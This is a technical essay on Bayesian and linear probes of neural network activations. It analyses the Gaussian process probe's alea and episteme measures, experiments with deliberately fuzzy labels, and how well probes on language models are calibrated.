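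The average has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation, which *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives in three steps. The cumulative bell curve Φ has almost the same shape as the logistic function, and the two have the same slope at 0 if the input to Φ is first multiplied by √(π/8). The average of Φ over a bell curve has an exact formula. Converting the result back to the logistic function gives

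judged probability ≈ logistic(m / √(1 + πk/8)).

With a latent mean of 4, the judged probability falls as the latent variance rises:

| Latent variance k | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.71 |

Moderation can change the order of the inputs, unlike rescaling an ordinary probe's outputs by one factor. An input with m = 4 and k = 10 gets 0.86, while one with m = 2.5 and k = 0 gets 0.92. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that the same averaging can bring a neural network's confidence closer to an even split on inputs far from its training data.

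For the GPP with Wang and colleagues' settings, one positive label has these effects on a second input, depending on the cosine between the two activations:

| Cosine | Latent mean | Latent variance | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.50 |

So relevance depends entirely on the network's geometry. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one rabbit picture labelled positive gave a new rabbit picture a judged probability of 0.96. Adding a dog picture labelled negative lowered it to 0.60, which they attribute to the network having similar activations for rabbits and dogs.

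Moderation does little to correct the outputs for the eight coin-flip pictures. The GPP gives each positive training picture about 0.98, a new picture with a cosine of 0.8 to one of them about 0.93, and a typical unrelated picture 0.59 or 0.41. These outputs are less extreme than those of logistic regression without a penalty, but 0.98 is still far from the correct 0.5. This is expected, because the GPP's settings make a single label nearly decisive, which is wrong for coin flips.

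### Alea and episteme

Wang and colleagues summarise the posterior for each input with two further numbers, named after the two kinds of uncertainty. *Alea* is the average entropy of the label across the classifiers,

alea = E[−g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g)],

where E is the average over the posterior. It runs from 0, if every plausible classifier outputs 0 or 1, to log 2 = 0.69, if they all output 0.5. *Episteme* is the negative entropy of g itself,

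episteme = ∫ p(g) log p(g) dg,

where p(g) is the posterior density. It is 0 if g is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and grows without limit as the density concentrates. In the GPP it equals

m + 2E[log(1 + e⁻ᶠ)] − ½ log(2πek).

Episteme replaces subjective knowledge on Fox and Ülkümen's diagram, so a rational probe should not make extreme predictions when episteme is low. But episteme also rises as a prediction becomes more extreme, even when the evidence about f is no stronger. With the latent variance fixed at 1, episteme is about 0.2 at a judged probability of 0.5 and about 2.6 at 0.97. This happens because the logistic function compresses the ends of the scale. Latent values from −0.5 to 0.5 become probabilities from 0.38 to 0.62, while latent values from 3.5 to 4.5 become probabilities from 0.97 to 0.99, so the second distribution is far more concentrated.

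This isn't peculiar to the GPP. Among all distributions of g with a given average, the one with the greatest entropy has an exponential shape. It follows that if the average p is close to 1, episteme is at least about

−1 − log(1 − p).

An output of 0.97 has an episteme of at least 2.5, whatever the probe and however few labels it had. That minimum is higher than the episteme of 2.3 for the probe's judgement of the olive, which Wang and colleagues describe as one with "a high level of confidence". The rule against extreme predictions at low episteme is therefore partly built into the measure, so following it does not show that a probe is sensitive to evidence.

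The same bound raises doubt about one published figure. For the olive on a tree as a "blicket", Wang and colleagues report a judged probability of 91% and an episteme of 0.49. A distribution with an average of 0.91 has an episteme of at least 1.4, and this minimum also holds for averages over several pictures. Wang and colleagues presumably estimated the entropy differently.

Episteme also depends heavily on the prior. The following calculations are for a probe with no labels. *Mutual information*, in the fourth column, is the label's entropy at the judged probability, minus alea.

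| Prior | Alea | Episteme | Mutual information | Variance of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1), exact | 0.13 | 6.3 | 0.56 | 203 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1), as the GPP approximates it | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.3 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

An exact Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior has an episteme of 6.3 with no data because it concentrates g near 0 and 1. After five positive and five negative labels, ordinary updating would lower episteme to about 0.5, so the probe's measured "knowledge" would fall sharply even though it had much more evidence. The GPP avoids this result only because its log-normal approximation is so poor that the prior is almost flat. Following the advice to match the Beta distribution more closely would bring the problem back.

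Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that Beta(0.1, 0.1) is a more informative prior than Beta(1, 1) and that low episteme indicates an unfamiliar input when the prior is uninformative. In practice, they detect unfamiliar inputs using the latent variance, which is easier to compute and which they found less sensitive to the prior.

### Which number tracks the evidence?

Mutual information is the most common measure of epistemic uncertainty in machine learning. It is how much one further label is expected to reveal about which classifier is right, so unlike episteme it is high when the probe is ignorant. Wang and colleagues relate the two measures through the identity

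mutual information = H[g] − H[g | y],

where H[g] is the entropy of g now and H[g | y] its expected entropy after one more label y. Episteme keeps only the first term and reverses its sign. Dropping the second term makes the measure depend on the choice of scale, since the entropy of g and the entropy of f are different. Mutual information is the same on both scales.

For labels that all fall on the same activation, with ε = 0.1 and a strength of 5, the GPP's formulas give these values:

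| Labels | Judged probability | Latent variance | Episteme | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| One positive | 0.98 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.011 |
| Ten, half of them positive | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.3 | 0.008 |
| Ten, all positive | 0.99 | 0.24 | 4.3 | 0.001 |

Measured by episteme, one label gives more knowledge than ten divided labels. Mutual information ranks these two cases correctly, but its values for them are nearly the same. It also makes extreme predictions look well supported, because it can never exceed the entropy of the label, which is small when the judged probability is extreme. Only the latent variance differs greatly between one label and ten divided labels.

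However, the latent variance depends on more than the number of labels. Ten unanimous labels leave a higher variance than ten divided ones, because they show that f is high but not how high. The variance also falls just as fast if the kernel wrongly treats irrelevant pictures as relevant. It is still the best of the three for checking whether an extreme output rests on relevant observations, as long as the researcher tests the kernel separately.

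### Objections to dividing uncertainty by entropy

Alea plus mutual information equals the entropy of the label at the judged probability. Many researchers interpret the two terms as aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the equation but disagree with this interpretation.

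Their main complaint is that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. A learner who considers every g equally likely has a mutual information of only 0.28, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A learner who knows that g is either 0 or 1, but not which, scores 1 despite knowing more. Kirchhof and colleagues used this second learner to question the whole division. Mutual information also changes when a distribution moves without spreading out. It is 0.04 if g is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, but 0.08 if the range is 0.45 to 0.85.

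The aleatory term has a problem too, because the formula gives 0.72 when a learner who knows nothing about g can say only that the label's true entropy lies between 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues saw the effect in image classifiers trained on growing shares of two datasets. The estimate of aleatory uncertainty should have stayed level or risen towards its true value, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. In the table of priors, alea also ranges from 0.13 to 0.67 with no labels, when it contains no information about the concept.

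They also argue that epistemic and aleatory uncertainty should not add up to total uncertainty. At the start of learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives zero aleatory uncertainty, even if the concept is fuzzy.

Some of these results look less strange if we read mutual information as a forecast of how much the next label will teach the learner. A learner who knows that g is either 0 or 1 will know g exactly after one more label, while a learner with a flat prior will still know little about it. On that reading, the scores of 1 for the first learner and 0.28 for the second are correct, but they don't measure how much each learner already knows.

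Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) develop a reply along these lines in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They treat the two entropy terms as estimates of how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data and how much that data would remove, neither of which can be observed directly. In simple simulations where the exact answer was available, the estimates were poor with few observations and improved as data accumulated. Mutual information was a better estimate of what the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. This may explain why it is useful for choosing which inputs to label next, even when it poorly estimates how much uncertainty more data will eventually remove.

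They propose starting from a decision, the loss from getting it wrong, and a specific plan for collecting data, instead of the usual division. The reducible part of the uncertainty is then the expected fall in loss under that plan. For a probe, this part depends on which labels someone plans to collect. For example, the uncertainty about an olive may not change after a thousand more pictures of hammers but may mostly disappear after ten more pictures of olives.

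*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) partly defends the entropy formulas by deriving them from the expected logarithmic penalty. Other penalties lead to other measures, so the rival proposals need not contradict one another. The entropy terms are therefore a reasonable choice for a probe trained on the logarithmic penalty, but they may still be inaccurate with eight labels.

Another response is to keep the division and change the epistemic term. Mutual information is the average divergence between each classifier and their average. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) replaces it with the average divergence between pairs of classifiers. In the GPP, this equals the latent variance multiplied by the average of g(1 − g). With a latent variance of 1, this measure falls from 0.21 at a judged probability of 0.5 to 0.03 at 0.97, so it still makes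 an extreme prediction look better supported than a moderate one with the same latent variance.

Small ensembles have an additional limitation. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that N classifiers can't produce every combination of aleatory and epistemic terms when the aleatory term is below log(2)/N, which is 0.14 for five classifiers and 0.007 for a hundred. When all the classifiers are very confident, the epistemic term must be smaller than the aleatory one, whatever the training data. In the paper's experiments, the epistemic share of the total fell as networks grew larger and more confident, and rose with the number of networks in the ensemble. The GPP avoids this limit because it averages over a continuous distribution. A bootstrap ensemble of 100 linear probes is still subject to it, but only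 for outputs that are already close to certain.

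## Experiments with deliberately fuzzy labels

An experimenter who adds fuzziness to labels deliberately knows exactly how fuzzy they are, whereas annotators' answers only give an estimate of how fuzzy a concept is. For example, a label that stays positive with probability 0.75 has a ground-truth probability of 0.75. Wang and colleagues used this method to compare their Gaussian process probe (GPP) with a bootstrap ensemble of 100 linear probes.

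### Coloured rooms with unreliable labels

Wang and colleagues used 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The floor, the wall and the object each have one of ten colours, and the object also varies in size, shape and orientation. They sorted the colours into warm and cool and the sizes into small and large. They trained three convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier. One learned all 64 combinations of colours, size and shape, another only shape and size, and the third only the three colours.

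When the labels were reliable, GPP ranked pictures about as well as an ordinary linear probe, and both needed as few as ten labelled pictures for the colour concepts. The probes could also read colour from the network that had learned only shape and size. Wang and colleagues explain that colour is the only cue that separates the object from its background, so a network can't recognise the shape without it.

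The experiments with fuzzy labels used three concepts (warm floor, warm wall and warm object) and the network trained on all 64 combinations. Some positive labels were flipped to negative at random, and the negative labels were left unchanged. For example, a picture with a warm floor had a ground-truth probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the share of positive labels flipped, while a picture with a cool floor always had a probability of 0. Each probe's score was the Pearson correlation between its judged probabilities and the ground-truth probabilities.

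GPP had the higher correlation at every number of observations. When the ground-truth probability was 0.5, its outputs for warm pictures clustered around 0.5 as the number of labels grew. The ensemble gave extreme outputs from eight observations on, about half above 0.8 and half below 0.2. Its average was close to the truth, but almost every output was far from it. At a ground-truth probability of 0.25, more of its outputs fell below 0.2, so the average was again about right.

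The two probes' estimates of fuzziness (alea) differed in the same way. GPP's alea rose towards the correct value of 0.69 when half the positive labels were flipped and fell towards 0 when none were. With more than two observations, the ensemble's alea was low even for the fuzziest labels, because nearly all its members were confident.

Wang and colleagues also found that the ensemble had higher episteme with two observations than with more, which they call irrational. This may be due more to the measure than to the ensemble. Two observations allow only three different resamples (the first one twice, the second one twice, or one of each), so 100 probes can give at most three different outputs for a picture. An entropy estimate based on 100 values at only three points will make the distribution look very narrow, and episteme will therefore be high. Eight observations allow 6,435 different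 resamples, so the outputs can spread out.

### Near-perfect ranking and 50% accuracy

At a ground-truth probability of 0.25, GPP had an AUROC of almost 1 but an accuracy of only about 0.5, lower than the ensemble's. A good probe should get both of these scores. The correct output is 0.25 for a warm picture and 0 for a cool one, so every warm picture ranks above every cool one. But 0.25 is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the probe classifies every picture as negative. Its accuracy is then about 0.5 because Wang and colleagues scored accuracy against the original labels, in which about half the pictures are positive.

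The ensemble's higher accuracy is therefore no advantage. Suppose half the pictures are warm, and compare a probe that gives every warm picture 0.25 with one that gives a random quarter of them 1 and the rest 0:

| Output for warm pictures | Accuracy against original labels | Accuracy against new labels with the same flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for all | 50% | 87.5% |
| 1 for a quarter, 0 for the rest | 62.5% | 81% |

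The second probe does better only if the test labels are more reliable than the ones it learned from. If the positive labels are wrong three times in four, a researcher can recover the original categories by lowering the first probe's cut-off. At 0.1, it would classify every picture correctly.

### What correlation cannot detect

A correlation of 1 means only that the outputs lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the true probabilities. A probe that outputs 0.4 + 0.2q for an input with true probability q has a correlation of 1, but it outputs 0.45 when the true probability is 0.25 and 0.60 when it is 1. Its average error over the four settings is 0.20. A second probe that is correct at 1 and off by 0.1 at the other three values, too high half the time and too low half the time at each, has a smaller average error of 0.075 but a lower correlation of 0.96.

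This matters for GPP because its label strength of 5 compresses the scale. With many labels on one activation, shares of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 become outputs of about 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.99, yet the correlation between shares and outputs is still 0.99. Real activations differ from picture to picture, so the outputs in the experiment may not have matched these values exactly, but the compression would barely have lowered the published score.

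Correlation can also overstate how well the ensemble performs. A probe that outputs only 0 or 1, with the right frequency of 1s in each setting, would have a correlation of 0.58 with the truth on warm pictures alone. Adding an equal number of cool pictures, which it correctly gives 0, would raise the correlation to 0.80, although every output for a fuzzy label would still be wrong.

Another drawback of the setting that Wang and colleagues feature most, a ground-truth probability of 0.5, is that GPP also outputs 0.5 when it has no evidence. Outputs near 0.5 therefore don't show that it has learned anything. The settings of 0.25 and 0.75, which they report in an appendix, provide better evidence because the outputs have to move from 0.5 to the correct value.

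Their check on sensitivity to evidence is even weaker. They report that GPP made no extreme predictions at low episteme in any setting, but the definition of episteme nearly guarantees this result. Plotting the outputs against the latent variance, or simply against the number of relevant labels, would have tested whether the outputs respond to evidence.

Correlation remains a common score for this kind of work. For example, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) fits linear regressions to language models' activations to predict how divided people's answers to a question are, and evaluates them with Pearson correlation. Correlation is reasonable for finding the layers that carry the information, but it can't establish that an output of 0.7 corresponds to a true value of 0.7.

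### One rabbit and one olive

Wang and colleagues also give two small demonstrations on photographs. One is the rabbit example, which uses CoCa, a network trained on images and text. GPP gave a new rabbit a probability of 0.96 after one positive label on another rabbit, and 0.60 after a further negative label on a dog. A third label, on a different rabbit, raised both the probability and the episteme if it was positive, and lowered the probability to 0.37 if it was negative.

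The changes are in the right direction, but 0.96 is an extreme prediction from one example. GPP's formulas reproduce the 0.96 and the 0.60 if the rabbit pictures have a cosine of 0.90 with one another and 0.85 with the dog. They then give 0.34 for the last case, close to the reported 0.37. With those cosines, after only the first rabbit example, the probe would have given the dog, which turned out to be negative, a probability of 0.95, almost as high as the new rabbit's 0.96.

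The other demonstration concerns the olive:

| Concept | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Wang and colleagues don't say how many labelled pictures the 57% is based on or where the labels came from, so it is hard to know how impressive its match with the human figure is. The alea, at 0.63, is also a little low. It would be 0.68 if every olive picture had a judged probability of 57% and the probe were as certain of this as the episteme suggests. The lower value would make sense if the 57% were an average over several pictures whose outputs varied by about 0.16 either way. The match would then hold for olives on average but not for each picture.

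The blicket result is harder to defend. The probe gives the olive on the tree 91%, well above the 60% that Wang and colleagues imagine a person would give. They write that with low episteme "the judged probability should be closer to 0.5", and they use the blicket as their example of a concept about which the probe is very uncertain. The 91% seems to be an ordinary result of the settings. With an alea of 0.21, one positive label on a picture with a cosine of 0.73 to the new one would give 0.91.

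One possible reply is that GPP's prior assumes clear-cut concepts, and with that assumption a single label is strong evidence. The size of the assumption can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose that all members of a category, such as rabbits, have the same ground-truth probability. For a share c of categories it is 0 or 1, with equal chances, and for the rest it is 0.5. After one positive label on a rabbit, the probability of a positive label on another rabbit is

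(1 + c) / 2.

An answer of 0.96 is therefore right if 92% of categories are clear-cut. That may well be true of everyday nouns, so someone who probes only those could reasonably accept the 0.96.

But the reply addresses only one of the two kinds of uncertainty a probe can have. It concerns whether the label on a rabbit is reliable, and the calculation assumes that the new picture belongs to the same category. With the blicket, the uncertainty is about which things the word covers, even if its boundary is sharp. In GPP, the kernel determines this before any label arrives, and a cosine of 0.73 largely favours including olives. A similar cosine gave the wrong answer for the dog picture.

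GPP handled the flipped labels well. Its prior favours ground-truth probabilities near 0 and 1, which was wrong for warm pictures in three of the four settings, but the probe still moved towards intermediate values as it received more labels.

### Random noise as unfamiliar input

A rational probe should also become less confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. Wang and colleagues tested whether GPP's latent variance could identify such inputs. For 3D Shapes, they mixed 1,024 ordinary pictures with 1,024 images of random pixels. For photographs, they trained probes on ten pairs of animal categories, such as dogs and snakes, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested each probe on 128 new photographs of its two categories and 128 noise images, using activations from CoCa and an older image classifier, ResNet-50.

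GPP was the best detector or close to it on every task, and it needed few labels to do well. The other detectors included the ensemble, the distance to the nearest labelled example, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average of a category relative to that category's spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis distance did worse because a category's spread is hard to estimate when there are fewer labels than dimensions.

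Random noise is easy to tell apart from photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, whereas in random noise they are unrelated, so a few lines of code could separate the two without any network. The score also measures only whether the latent variance is higher for noise than for photographs. Users of the probe's output need to know whether the judged probability moves back towards 0.5, which the score doesn't measure.

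Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, set a harder task with mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs, which people can still recognise but on which a classifier's accuracy fell by 27%. The 18 methods they tested on this task, including a Gaussian process on a network's last layer, performed very differently. One designed to be sensitive to distance from the training data had an AUROC of only 0.675. The Mahalanobis distance did best, probably because they had tuned it on these same corruptions. Its advantage vanished when the corruptions were one step more severe.

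### Flipped labels and vague concepts

Randomly flipping labels makes every warm floor equally fuzzy, from deep red to the yellow closest to green. In real vague categories, the ground-truth probability changes gradually from clear cases to doubtful ones. People agree that apples are fruit and hammers aren't, but disagree about olives. In the experiment, the probe only has to learn two probabilities, one for warm pictures and one for cool ones, and the network had already learned to tell warm from cool. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a probe can identify which members of a category are doubtful.

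The flips also go only from positive to negative, so the experiment in effect simulates annotators who often miss a warm floor but never call a floor warm when it isn't. With real concepts, people vary in both directions, sometimes saying yes to an acorn and sometimes no to an olive.

There is some evidence that artificial and human uncertainty differ in practice. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* had people relabel handwritten digits to measure how uncertain they were. Models trained on the resulting soft labels were uncertain about the same digits as people, whereas models trained on synthetic labels were not. Good results with randomly flipped labels therefore don't guarantee good results on cases that people find unclear, such as olives.

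Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark suggests that the natural version is hard. They compared each method's uncertainty with how much people disagreed when labelling the same photographs. Nearly all the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. Ties in the human data make a perfect score impossible, but the best achievable score is unknown. The benchmark tested whole classifiers, most trained for longer and on far more data than a typical probe.

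In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) ran the closest later test of a Bayesian probe with noisy labels. They attached a Bayesian classifier to a network with fixed weights, as GPP does, and trained it on 50,000 small photographs after replacing between 10% and 50% of the labels at random. This noise should mainly increase the estimate of aleatory uncertainty, but for each 1% change in that estimate, the epistemic estimate changed by 0.7% to 1.8%. When they trained a whole network in a Bayesian way, the change was at most 0.04%.

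Toure and Stephens attribute the difference to the fixed network, whose features were not trained to support good uncertainty estimates. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that cause, because the fixed network was a ResNet and the other network was much smaller. Some increase in epistemic uncertainty is also correct, since a noisy label gives less information about the right classifier than a reliable one. Still, a nearly proportional change is a bad sign for anyone who wants to interpret the two estimates separately. GPP has exact formulas where Toure and Stephens use approximations, so it may do better, but it needs the same test.

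de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, describe what such a test requires. Each estimate should follow its own kind of uncertainty and should not respond to the other kind. Checking only the first requirement is not enough, because a probe could report its total uncertainty under both names and pass. They therefore vary the amount of training data with the noise held fixed, and then the noise with the amount of data held fixed. In their tests of four kinds of Bayesian network, estimates of aleatory uncertainty usually rose as the training set grew, although the labels were no noisier.

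With half the positive labels flipped, GPP's alea could also be low at first, and it rose towards 0.69 as observations accumulated. Wang and colleagues present this as rational, and an estimate should improve with evidence. But low alea based on only a few labels does not show that the concept is clear-cut.

### A better experiment

3D Shapes could support a more demanding version of the same study. A researcher could order the ten floor colours from clearly cool to clearly warm and give them different probabilities of a positive label, say 0, 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95, 1 and 1, instead of flipping labels at one rate. Positive and negative labels would then both be unreliable near the boundary and reliable away from it. The network should not have learned the warm-cool distinction, since such training might erase the differences between shades. A probe trained on the same layer's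 activations for many thousands of pictures would show how much of the gradation survives there, and therefore how well any probe could do.

The comparison also needs stronger baselines. Wang and colleagues describe no tuning of the ensemble's logistic regressions and no recalibration of their outputs. A penalty on the weights would have made those outputs less extreme. Another possible baseline is the linear probe in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which is trained to minimise the Brier score and intended to be well calibrated. Eight labels are too few to set any aside for tuning, but a researcher could tune every method on one set of concepts and test it on another, including GPP's prior and label strength and the penalty on an ordinary probe. This would require many more than three concepts.

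With many concepts, researchers could also judge whether extreme predictions after one or two labels are justified. If they set the share of concepts that are clear-cut, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for each sample of labels. In the simple case above, one positive label justifies a prediction of 0.60 when a fifth of the categories are clear-cut and 0.975 when 95% are. A probe that gives 0.96 in both cases fails to use the information that the tuning concepts provide about this share.

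Judging a probe trained on a small sample only against the ground-truth probability would be unfair. Suppose a probe is trained on four warm pictures, and each label stays positive with probability 0.25. There is a 32% chance that all four labels are negative, and a probe that then gives warm pictures a low probability has made no mistake. Drawing new labels for the same pictures a hundred times would separate errors caused by unlucky labels from errors caused by the method. The ensemble's output for a given picture would probably swing between the extremes from one draw to the next.

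The score should be the distance from the ground truth on each input, with correlation reported alongside it. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this for text in *ProbabilityBench*. They simulate an outcome, such as whether a company defaults on its debts, and write a memo that leaves out some of the facts that decided it, so the exact probability of the outcome given the memo is known. For one company it is 0.123. They compare this probability with the one a model states, using the same divergence that Singh and colleagues used for annotators' shares. Anyone with access to a model's activations could also train probes on the memos. The uncertainty in the memos comes from missing facts, not vague words, so they would complement the coloured floors rather than replace them.

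To study natural vagueness, the researcher could train the probe on one randomly chosen answer for each CIFAR-10H photograph and keep the remaining answers for the test. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares sampling labels this way with training on soft labels, with the annotators' distribution as the target in both cases.

A more realistic test of unfamiliar inputs needs no new data. A probe trained on cats and dogs could be applied to the images of snakes, birds and fish from the other ImageNet pairs, which look like proper photographs but have no correct label under the concept. Recording both the judged probability and the latent variance would show whether the probability becomes less extreme or only the variance rises. Google Research has published code for GPP, the ensemble and several of the competing detectors, so much of this would require only new labels and a different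 score.

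## How well calibrated probes on language models are

Researchers who probe language models, unlike experimenters who flip labels, don't know the probability that a given medical statement is true or that a chatbot has answered correctly. They therefore compare probe outputs with yes-or-no labels, and most report an expected calibration error (ECE), with values ranging from under 0.01 to 0.40.

### Probes against the model's own answers

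*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of two ways to get a probability for each answer to a question from a language model. The first uses the probability that the model itself assigns to the answer. The second uses a linear probe, trained with the logarithmic penalty on the model's final-layer activation after it processed the question and answer. The paper tested both methods on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, whose activations have 4,096 entries in the case of GPT-J. The questions came from three datasets, each with about 10,000 training questions, covering general knowledge, school science and claims about well-known people and things.

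In Liu and colleagues' plots for GPT-J, the probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the model's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated only on the science questions. The probes were also more accurate, by less than one percentage point on general knowledge and by 21 points on the claims. They attribute much of the probes' success to better calibration on uncertain answers rather than to a larger number of confident correct answers.

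The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the model was given none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled answers, it was more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets. They report calibration only in plots, so there is no ECE to compare with later work.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with five newer models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Kale asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, and trained probes to predict whether its answer was right. After the model had answered, the probes' ECE was 0.17 lower than the stated confidence's on factual questions, 0.18 lower on logic and 0.06 lower on mathematics. But the advantage may not hold for every model. The stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose activations are not public,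 had an ECE of 0.08 on factual questions, compared with 0.10 for the average probe on the smaller models.

### Results that seem to disagree

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto report the worst figures in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They probed four models for whether a medical statement is correct. They paired each of 500 exam questions with one right and one wrong answer, then had another language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet prose. They trained each probe on 800 textbook-style statements with the logarithmic penalty. Averaged over the four models and four styles, the raw ECE was 0.341 on a test set of 100 statements and 0.29 on the full set of 200 held-out statements.

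The probes in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) were very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.010 on all four datasets checked. The researchers trained them to tell machine-written text from human writing, using 1,500 texts and reducing each layer's activation to its 100 directions of greatest variation. One version fitted a probe to each layer and averaged the scores, and another fitted a single probe to all the layers joined together.

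The probes in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, by Radharapu and colleagues, fall in between. A judge here is a language model that decides which of two responses to a prompt is better. The probe uses the judge's last activation to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. Its training set had 4,000 verdicts, half on tasks with a correct answer and half on human preferences, and its loss was the Brier score. For the six judges with a standard architecture, the probe's ECE on tasks with a correct answer was between 0.018 and 0.075. The judges' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07 to 0.21, as did most estimates based on asking the judge ten times.

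| What the probe predicts | Training examples | Entries per input | Loss | Test items | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical statement is correct (textbook style) | 800 | 2,304 to 4,096 | Logarithmic | 200 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Model's factual answer is right | 600 | 128 | Logarithmic | 400 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Model's mathematical answer is right | 600 | 128 | Logarithmic | 400 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
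| Text is machine-written (one probe per layer) | 1,500 | 100 | Logarithmic | 500 | 1.00 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Text is machine-written (layers joined) | 1,500 | 3,200 | Logarithmic | 500 | 1.00 | 0.000 to 0.007 |
| Judge's verdict is correct | 4,000 | 4,096 to 8,192 | Brier | about 10,000 | 0.52 to 0.71, on a different test | 0.018 to 0.075 |

(The AUROC figures for Kale's probes, in the second and third rows, come from a separate run with somewhat more training data.)

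Calibration seems to depend most on how hard the concept is. The machine-text probes ranked almost every machine-written text above every human one. A probe that makes no mistakes can be badly calibrated only by being underconfident, and its ECE is the average distance between its outputs and the correct end of the scale. An ECE of 0.005 then means an average output of about 0.995 for the correct class. This is a weak test of calibration, because an overconfident probe would also score well. On a harder benchmark of Wikipedia edits, the AUROC fell as low as 0.89, but the ECE figures cover only the easy datasets. Quaremba and colleagues also calculated ECE from the probes' projection scores, which are not probabilities, and they describe no conversion in their account of the test.

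Kale used the same penalty, number of examples and input size for every subject, which separates the effect of difficulty from those other causes. After the model had answered, the ECE rose from 0.10 for factual questions to 0.15 for logic and 0.22 for mathematics, while the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.72 to 0.67. Probes that partly fit chance patterns would be expected to behave this way, because a weaker signal makes their outputs right less often but no less extreme.

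The number of training examples per activation entry explains less about calibration than the theory of over-confidence might suggest. The joined machine-text probe had about half an example per entry, against 15 for the single-layer version, and its ECE was if anything lower. The ratio does seem to matter for concepts of middling difficulty. Kale's factual probes and Mishra and colleagues' medical probes had similar AUROCs and similar numbers of training examples, but Kale reduced the activations to 128 entries, which left nearly five examples per entry. The medical probes had between 0.2 and 0.35 examples per entry, and their ECE was about twice as high. Layer choice may also have contributed to this difference, because Kale chose the layer with the lowest ECE on validation data, whereas Mishra and colleagues chose the one with the highest AUROC.

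The medical probes had only a very weak L2 penalty. Their setting of C = 1 with 800 examples corresponds to λ = 0.00125 in the notation used for the eight coin-flip pictures. In that example, a stronger penalty of λ = 0.01 still produced outputs of 0.999.

### Does the Brier score make better probes?

Radharapu and colleagues compared training on the Brier score with training on the logarithmic penalty. On tasks with a correct answer, the Brier score gave a lower ECE for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters (0.037 against 0.150) and for a Qwen judge (0.081 against 0.128). It had no advantage for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (0.133 against 0.129).

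Kale, by contrast, found that ridge regression, which minimises squared error with an L2 penalty, was less well calibrated than logistic regression. When trained on right-or-wrong labels from after the answer, ridge regression had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22 to 0.33, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 for logistic regression.

Both losses are proper scoring rules, so the difference must lie in how far the optimiser goes in fitting a limited set of training labels. Radharapu and colleagues' probe has no logistic function and uses the weighted sum itself as the probability, cut off at 0 and 1. The penalty on a positive example is then smallest at a sum of exactly 1, so minimising the loss does not push the weights to grow without limit. But 4,000 examples in 8,192 dimensions can still be fitted perfectly, with every training output at 0 or 1. The researchers made only ten passes through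 the data, in small steps and with a mild pull on the weights towards zero, which may have helped calibration as much as the choice of loss did.

Soft labels improved calibration in Kale's experiments. Kale first trained a probe on activations from after the answer, then used its probabilities as targets for a second probe that uses only the question. With 500 training examples, the second probe had an average ECE of 0.186, compared with 0.225 for a question-only probe trained on right-or-wrong labels. The targets themselves had an ECE of 0.167.

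### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

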